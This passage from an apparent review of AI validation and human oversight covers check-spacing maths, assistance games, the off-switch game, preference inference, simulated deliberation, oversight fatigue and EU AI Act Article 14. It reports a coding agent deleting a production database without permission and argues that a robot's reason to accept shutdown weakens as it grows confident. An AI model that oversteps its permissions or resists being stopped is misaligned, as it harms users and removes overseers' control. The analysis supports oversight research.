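6. So human judgment is a permanent part of any AI system that serves human purposes.

Their example is an entry in a paper's bibliography. A checker who reads only the citing paper can't tell whether the cited work exists, because a made-up entry can have authors, a title, a journal and a year just as a real one does. Searching the literature settles the question. Li and colleagues cite an audit which found that early in 2026 about one biomedical paper in 277 cited a work that does not exist.

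Lahiri's request to "remove duplicates" fits the same pattern, because nothing in the request or the resulting code shows which list the programmer wanted.

The proof is short and correct, but it applies only where two such runs can occur. Li and colleagues point out that someone has to show this for each system, and that the fact that an outsider set the goal is not enough to show it. Lean's kernel, for instance, needs nothing from outside to check whether a proof proves the stated theorem.

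### Outside information and human authority

Information from outside the record can come from software or sensors as well as people. For example, software can search a library catalog, and a sensor can report whether a lander's leg is on the ground. Li and colleagues accept this, allowing data, sensors and automated checkers to carry the principal's standards. They would also automate routine checks once somebody has validated them.

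The proof doesn't assume that the monitor is a computer, so it applies equally to a human expert who sees only the record. JPL's experts were in roughly this position when they relied on Lockheed Martin's account of the lander's software.

The human part of the conclusion therefore depends entirely on the premise that authority over the goal traces back to people. That premise is about who is entitled to decide, which a theorem about records cannot establish. Li and colleagues limit their argument to AI that serves human purposes and leave society to judge whether a principal's standard is legitimate. With those limits, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. If a system exists to serve people's purposes, and people decide what those purposes are, then people have a part in validating it.

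Someone could argue that a wise enough AI should decide what is good for people, as parents do for small children. The usual reply is that adults are entitled to run their own lives, even badly. That seems right, but it is a moral argument and would hold equally well if every record were complete.

The premise also allows people's part to be very small. A hospital's directors could tell an AI to "run the hospital well" and never check on it again. Authority would still trace back to them, although the AI would make nearly every judgment about what patients need.

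The premise also doesn't settle which people count. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit distinguish an AI system that serves its operator's goals from one that also serves the wider groups it affects. On the 737 MAX, a monitor aligned with Boeing and its airline customers would have tried to avoid simulator training for pilots, a goal in which passengers had no say.

Li and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether the system will keep its goal forever, even given the system's description. A system could, for example, simulate another program and switch goals if that program ever stops. Predicting the switch would mean predicting whether an arbitrary program stops, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can always do this.

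The theorem matters less in practice than it may seem. An algorithm can still check a fixed number of steps by simulating them, and it can be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem also gives no reason to think people could make the prediction. It does support checking a system while it runs instead of trying to settle everything beforehand.

### How far apart to place the checks

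Li and colleagues give a rule for spacing those checks. Suppose each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided all the steps before it were correct. Then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p* multiplied by itself *L* times. The designer chooses a target τ, the lowest acceptable probability that a whole stretch is correct before anyone checks it from outside. The longest stretch that meets the target is

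pᴸ ≥ τ, so L* = the largest whole number not above ln τ / ln p

For *p* = 0.95 and τ = 0.5, this gives

ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = −0.693 / −0.0513 ≈ 13.5, so L* = 13

If each step is correct with probability *p* = 0.95, the probability that all steps are correct is 0.513 for 13 steps and 0.488 for 14, so a target of 0.5 allows 13 steps between checks. A target of 0.9 allows only 2. If the AI improves to *p* = 0.99 and the target stays at 0.5, the limit rises to 68 steps, and it grows without bound as *p* approaches 1. So the rule gives no reason why checks should stay frequent, or why a person should make them.

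The rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, but it does make other assumptions:

- Each stretch starts from a correct state, and *p* holds for every step along the way.
- A step counts as correct only if it has done no irreversible damage. In 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database without permission. A check several steps later would have been too late, so Li and colleagues also want one before any serious irreversible action.
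- Somebody has measured *p* by comparing real steps with a trusted standard.

The last assumption matters most for validation. Before anyone can report that 95 percent of an agent's steps are correct, somebody has to decide what "correct" means for the task. People can use the rule to decide how often to apply that standard, but not whether the standard is right.

The target also covers only what happens before the check. At τ = 0.5, nearly half of the stretches may contain an error, so everything depends on the checker. Suppose the checker finds and repairs 99 percent of errors and never spoils correct work. A stretch of 13 steps then leaves an error behind with probability at most

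(1 − 0.513) × 0.01 ≈ 0.0049

A task of 100 steps has eight such stretches, and the probability that at least one check fails is at most 3.8 percent.

### Inferring the goal

People may have authority over the goal without being able to write it down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that a designer's real preferences are too complex to specify exactly, so an AI agent always pursues an approximation of them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have proposed that AI should treat the goal as unknown and infer it from what people do.

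*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, but only the human knows those preferences. Other researchers have called this an assistance game, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023).

In one example, the human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot sees which items the human made, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

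Suppose θ = 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a human working alone would make two staples. But a robot that expects this will infer from two staples that θ is between 0 and 0.5, and will make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each and the robot interprets this correctly, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's production.

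So the human does better by teaching and the robot by learning, although neither is programmed to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". Their proofs and experiments assume a human who already knows θ and whose preferences stay fixed. EvalGen's participants met neither condition, since their criteria drifted while they were marking tweets. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, in which a robot helps with cooking, but called this "still far from addressing value alignment" in the real world.

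*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) examines how uncertainty about the goal can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. For example, a robot might think an action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10.

| What the robot does | Average value to the user |
|---|---|
| Acts at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Asks a user who always judges correctly | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |
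| Asks a user who is wrong 45 percent of the time | 0.6 × 0.55 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.45 × 10 = 1.5 |

A robot benefits from asking its user only while the user has information that it lacks. It would have little reason to ask if it became nearly certain of the user's preferences, or if it expected the user to judge them poorly. This argument for human control therefore gets weaker as AI gets better at inferring what people want.

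### A written goal as evidence

A specification can also be evidence of what its author meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who writes a scoring rule for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects the robot to encounter grass and dirt, so the rule favors dirt paths over lawns. When the robot comes across lava, the rule's score for it is meaningless because she didn't anticipate it.

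The robot should ask why Alice wrote this rule. The paper assumes that she was more likely to choose a rule if it led to good behavior in the places she had in mind:

P(written rule | true goal) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the behavior it produces there)

Here β measures how good Alice is at writing rules. The places she had in mind contained no lava, so she would have been equally likely to write this rule whether she hated lava or didn't care about it. The rule therefore gives no evidence of how she feels about lava, though it is good evidence of how she feels about grass. The robot considers many goals that Alice might have had and takes the route whose worst score under any of them is highest, which is the route around the lava.

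In simulated grid worlds, this robot drove into lava less often than one that followed the rule literally, even when it had no label for lava and saw only 50 measurements of each square. It did worse when the rule depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

This contributes to validation because the robot detects that it has left the conditions under which its designer wrote the specification. But it avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". They expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential.

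Lava is also easy to drive around, but some unplanned situations have no safe option. Even if the A320's software had recognized the one-legged landing at Warsaw as outside its designers' plans, caution wouldn't have favored either locking or unlocking the spoilers, because both carry a serious risk. Somebody has to decide which risk to take.

### Why behavior alone does not reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot learn what people want just by watching them, because it must also infer how well they pursue it. Someone who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing, and watching more games will not show which.

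In their notation, *R* is what a person wants and *p* is the planner, the process that turns wants into behavior. If *p* applied to *R* produces a certain behavior, then the opposite planner applied to the opposite wants produces the same behavior:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

For any set of wants and any behavior, some planner would turn those wants into that behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI can already predict correctly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation could not help.

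Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, fails here because reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the length of a description. Some absurd explanations are also simpler than the true one, such as that people want to do everything they do, including their mistakes. The true explanation has to include many details about human error, for example that an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

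An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They point out that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. They think an AI with a few of these assumptions might learn the rest from data.

Language models have a large advantage here. They were trained on enormous amounts of text in which people explain what they want and apologize for their mistakes, and have probably absorbed many of the assumptions people share. They can also ask users what they mean. LaCroix argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that communication in language is necessary for robust alignment with human values. The theorem also applies to human observers, so it can't show that a human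 analyst will always understand users better than an AI.

But people share these assumptions only up to a point. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. An AI that has learned to tell what people want from what they do by mistake has learned it from some people rather than others. Where people disagree, an AI with better inference can describe the disagreement, but the choice of a side belongs to whoever has authority over the system.

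### Simulating public deliberation

For questions that affect everyone, that authority might belong to the public. But public deliberation is slow, and AI systems face many value questions. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) suggests extending deliberation by having language models simulate it. Its examples of value questions include whether a model should refuse to tell a racist joke and what it should say about abortion. Leike expected harder questions later, such as which drugs are safe enough to approve. He wanted something people could build fairly soon that would improve on the status quo. He then led alignment research at OpenAI, but presented the proposal as his own idea and not necessarily his employer's view.

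His subtitle presents this as a step towards "coherent extrapolated volition". Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* defines the term roughly as what most existing people would agree in wanting if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does, and understood themselves perfectly.

*Democratic AI Constitution Round Robin Debate and Synthesis* presents a small scheme of this kind, in which a language model represents groups such as liberals and environmentalists, simulates a debate between their constitutions, and merges the results. The description of liberals is three sentences long, so whoever wrote those sentences and chose the groups had a lot of influence over the outcome.

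The best argument for simulation is that a model trained on real deliberations could be a better guide to public opinion than a few employees of an AI company, and it could answer thousands of questions. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* page points out that, by default, a small share of the people affected make these decisions.

One difficulty is that simulated people have been least accurate on unfamiliar questions and for some of the groups that institutions already overlook. Developers could check a sample of simulated deliberations against real ones, but they could never do this for Yudkowsky's idealized people, because no such people exist.

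Even a perfectly accurate simulation would not settle who has the authority to decide. A poll that predicts an election exactly doesn't put anyone in office, and the losers accept the election result because they had a vote. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) objects on these grounds to using language models to replace fair procedures or to automate parts of democracy that have value in themselves. The objection is strong for laws and for the general rules of widely used AI models, but weaker for the details of how a model phrases a refusal, because few people would take the time to discuss them.

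AI can also help real people deliberate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* explains that existing online platforms group participants by how they vote on short statements, which can miss their reasons. Language models can work with those reasons too. The Collective Intelligence Project has run public processes on AI with Anthropic and OpenAI. A developer could use such processes to set general principles, simulate deliberation only on the minor questions that follow from them, and let people appeal the results.

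### Who validates the validator?

If an AI validates a system, somebody has to check how well it does so. If another AI does that checking, it needs to be checked too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a related objection to methods in which language models check themselves or each other: "It is AI evaluating AI, with no external ground truth". If training has taught a model an error, the model will repeat it each time it is asked, and different models often share errors. Liu and colleagues want AI to set out its reasoning patterns in a form that people can inspect and approve.

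But a human validator would also have to be checked, and so would the person who checked the validator. In practice there are two separate problems, and they end in different ways.

Researchers can test whether a validator is accurate by comparing its findings with known facts, as when they try out auditors on models with planted faults. AI can do much of this work. Who makes the final decision is a separate question of authority, which ultimately rests with an institution. Cover Oregon's board had the final say on its website because the law gave it that power, not because anyone had shown its judgment to be reliable.

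Leike is more hopeful about the problem of accuracy. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit with a podcast about AI, that for many tasks "evaluation is easier than generation". If so, people could check the work of an AI more capable than themselves. Machine-checked proofs are the best example.

Checking work is not always much easier than doing it. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) discusses university students who use AI for mathematics. Some checks are limited and take little effort, but others take almost as much skill as doing the work. He recommends that students learn to construct something before they delegate it, and that they delegate only as much as they can verify independently. He leaves open whether learning has to happen in that order.

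Validation includes both kinds of check. A clinic nurse can quickly see that a summary has left out a patient's allergy. But noticing that a 200-page specification has left out a need nobody mentioned is nearly as hard as writing a good one. Leike's reply therefore works better for judging outputs than for finding out what people need.

### Who answers for a failure

Another argument for keeping people involved is that somebody has to answer for the result. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, although the airline did not allow such claims. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, as Li and colleagues recount.

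The ruling shows that a company can't pass its liability to its software, but not that a person has to check the software's output. An airline could automate every check and still be liable for mistakes, just as a building's owner is liable for a lift without an attendant. Accountability requires a person or institution that can pay compensation or lose a license, which gives them a reason to choose good checks, whether people or machines carry them out.

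Requiring a person's signature at the end can make accountability worse. Li and colleagues use the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes most of the blame for a system they could barely control. For example, if a doctor had 30 seconds to approve each AI diagnosis, the hospital would have someone to blame, but patients would be no safer. A signature is meaningful only if the signer has enough evidence and time to make a judgment, and the power to refuse.

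### How well people oversee AI

All these arguments give people a role, so it matters how well they perform it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green questions rules that require human oversight before anyone has tested whether people can provide it. Li and colleagues, who cite Green, also describe an analysis of 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. Because this result is an average across many kinds of task, some combinations may still have done better than either alone.

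Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks the user for permission to continue. After enough requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving. People also tend to accept an automated suggestion even when it is wrong. Experienced programmers have treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, and assumed that code is right if it passes its tests.

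Over time, people who no longer do the work may lose the skill to judge it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation", in which the machine takes over the routine work and leaves the hardest cases to operators who are out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues also worry that developers may train new models on feedback from overseers who have stopped checking properly.

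Their position paper draws together studies from many fields, and some of its evidence on language models is preliminary. The approval problem is the most convincing part because it can arise simply from a person having too many requests to review, without any lasting loss of skill.

The effect on safety can be large. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a check every 13, a checker who repaired 99 percent of errors kept the probability of a failed check below 3.8 percent. If the checker repairs only 80 percent, that limit rises to about 56 percent. Both limits are calculated as if the checker never spoils correct work, though people sometimes do.

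This is a good argument for giving AI more of the checking, but not for giving it authority over the goal. A hospital that reads AI reports carelessly is still the one entitled to decide what care it offers. Careless oversight does weaken that authority in practice, since directors who approve whatever the AI proposes are making the decision only formally.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight and improve it. They recommend that developers add pauses at important moments and help users regain their sense of what the agent is doing. They also recommend that employers rotate overseers, train them to recognize fatigue, and give them enough practice to keep their skills. Giving overseers fewer and more important decisions would probably help too, because a person can think about each of ten changes of goal a month but not about each of 500 requests a day.

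### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, those used where failures could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Developers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and its context. The overseers must be able to:

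- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- intervene in the system or stop it.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply these duties to uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Article 14 already binds the first group unless that postponement took effect.

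The article lists what overseers must be able to do, but a company also needs a way to show that its overseers can do it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the requirement into seven checks, such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time and that the system keeps logs nobody can secretly alter. The paper classes all seven as controls, which examine processes and documents, and none as tests, which measure what happens. A company could probably pass them with an overseer who approved every output unread. A direct test would be to plant errors in the system's output and count how many the overseer catches, and an AI could run that test every week.
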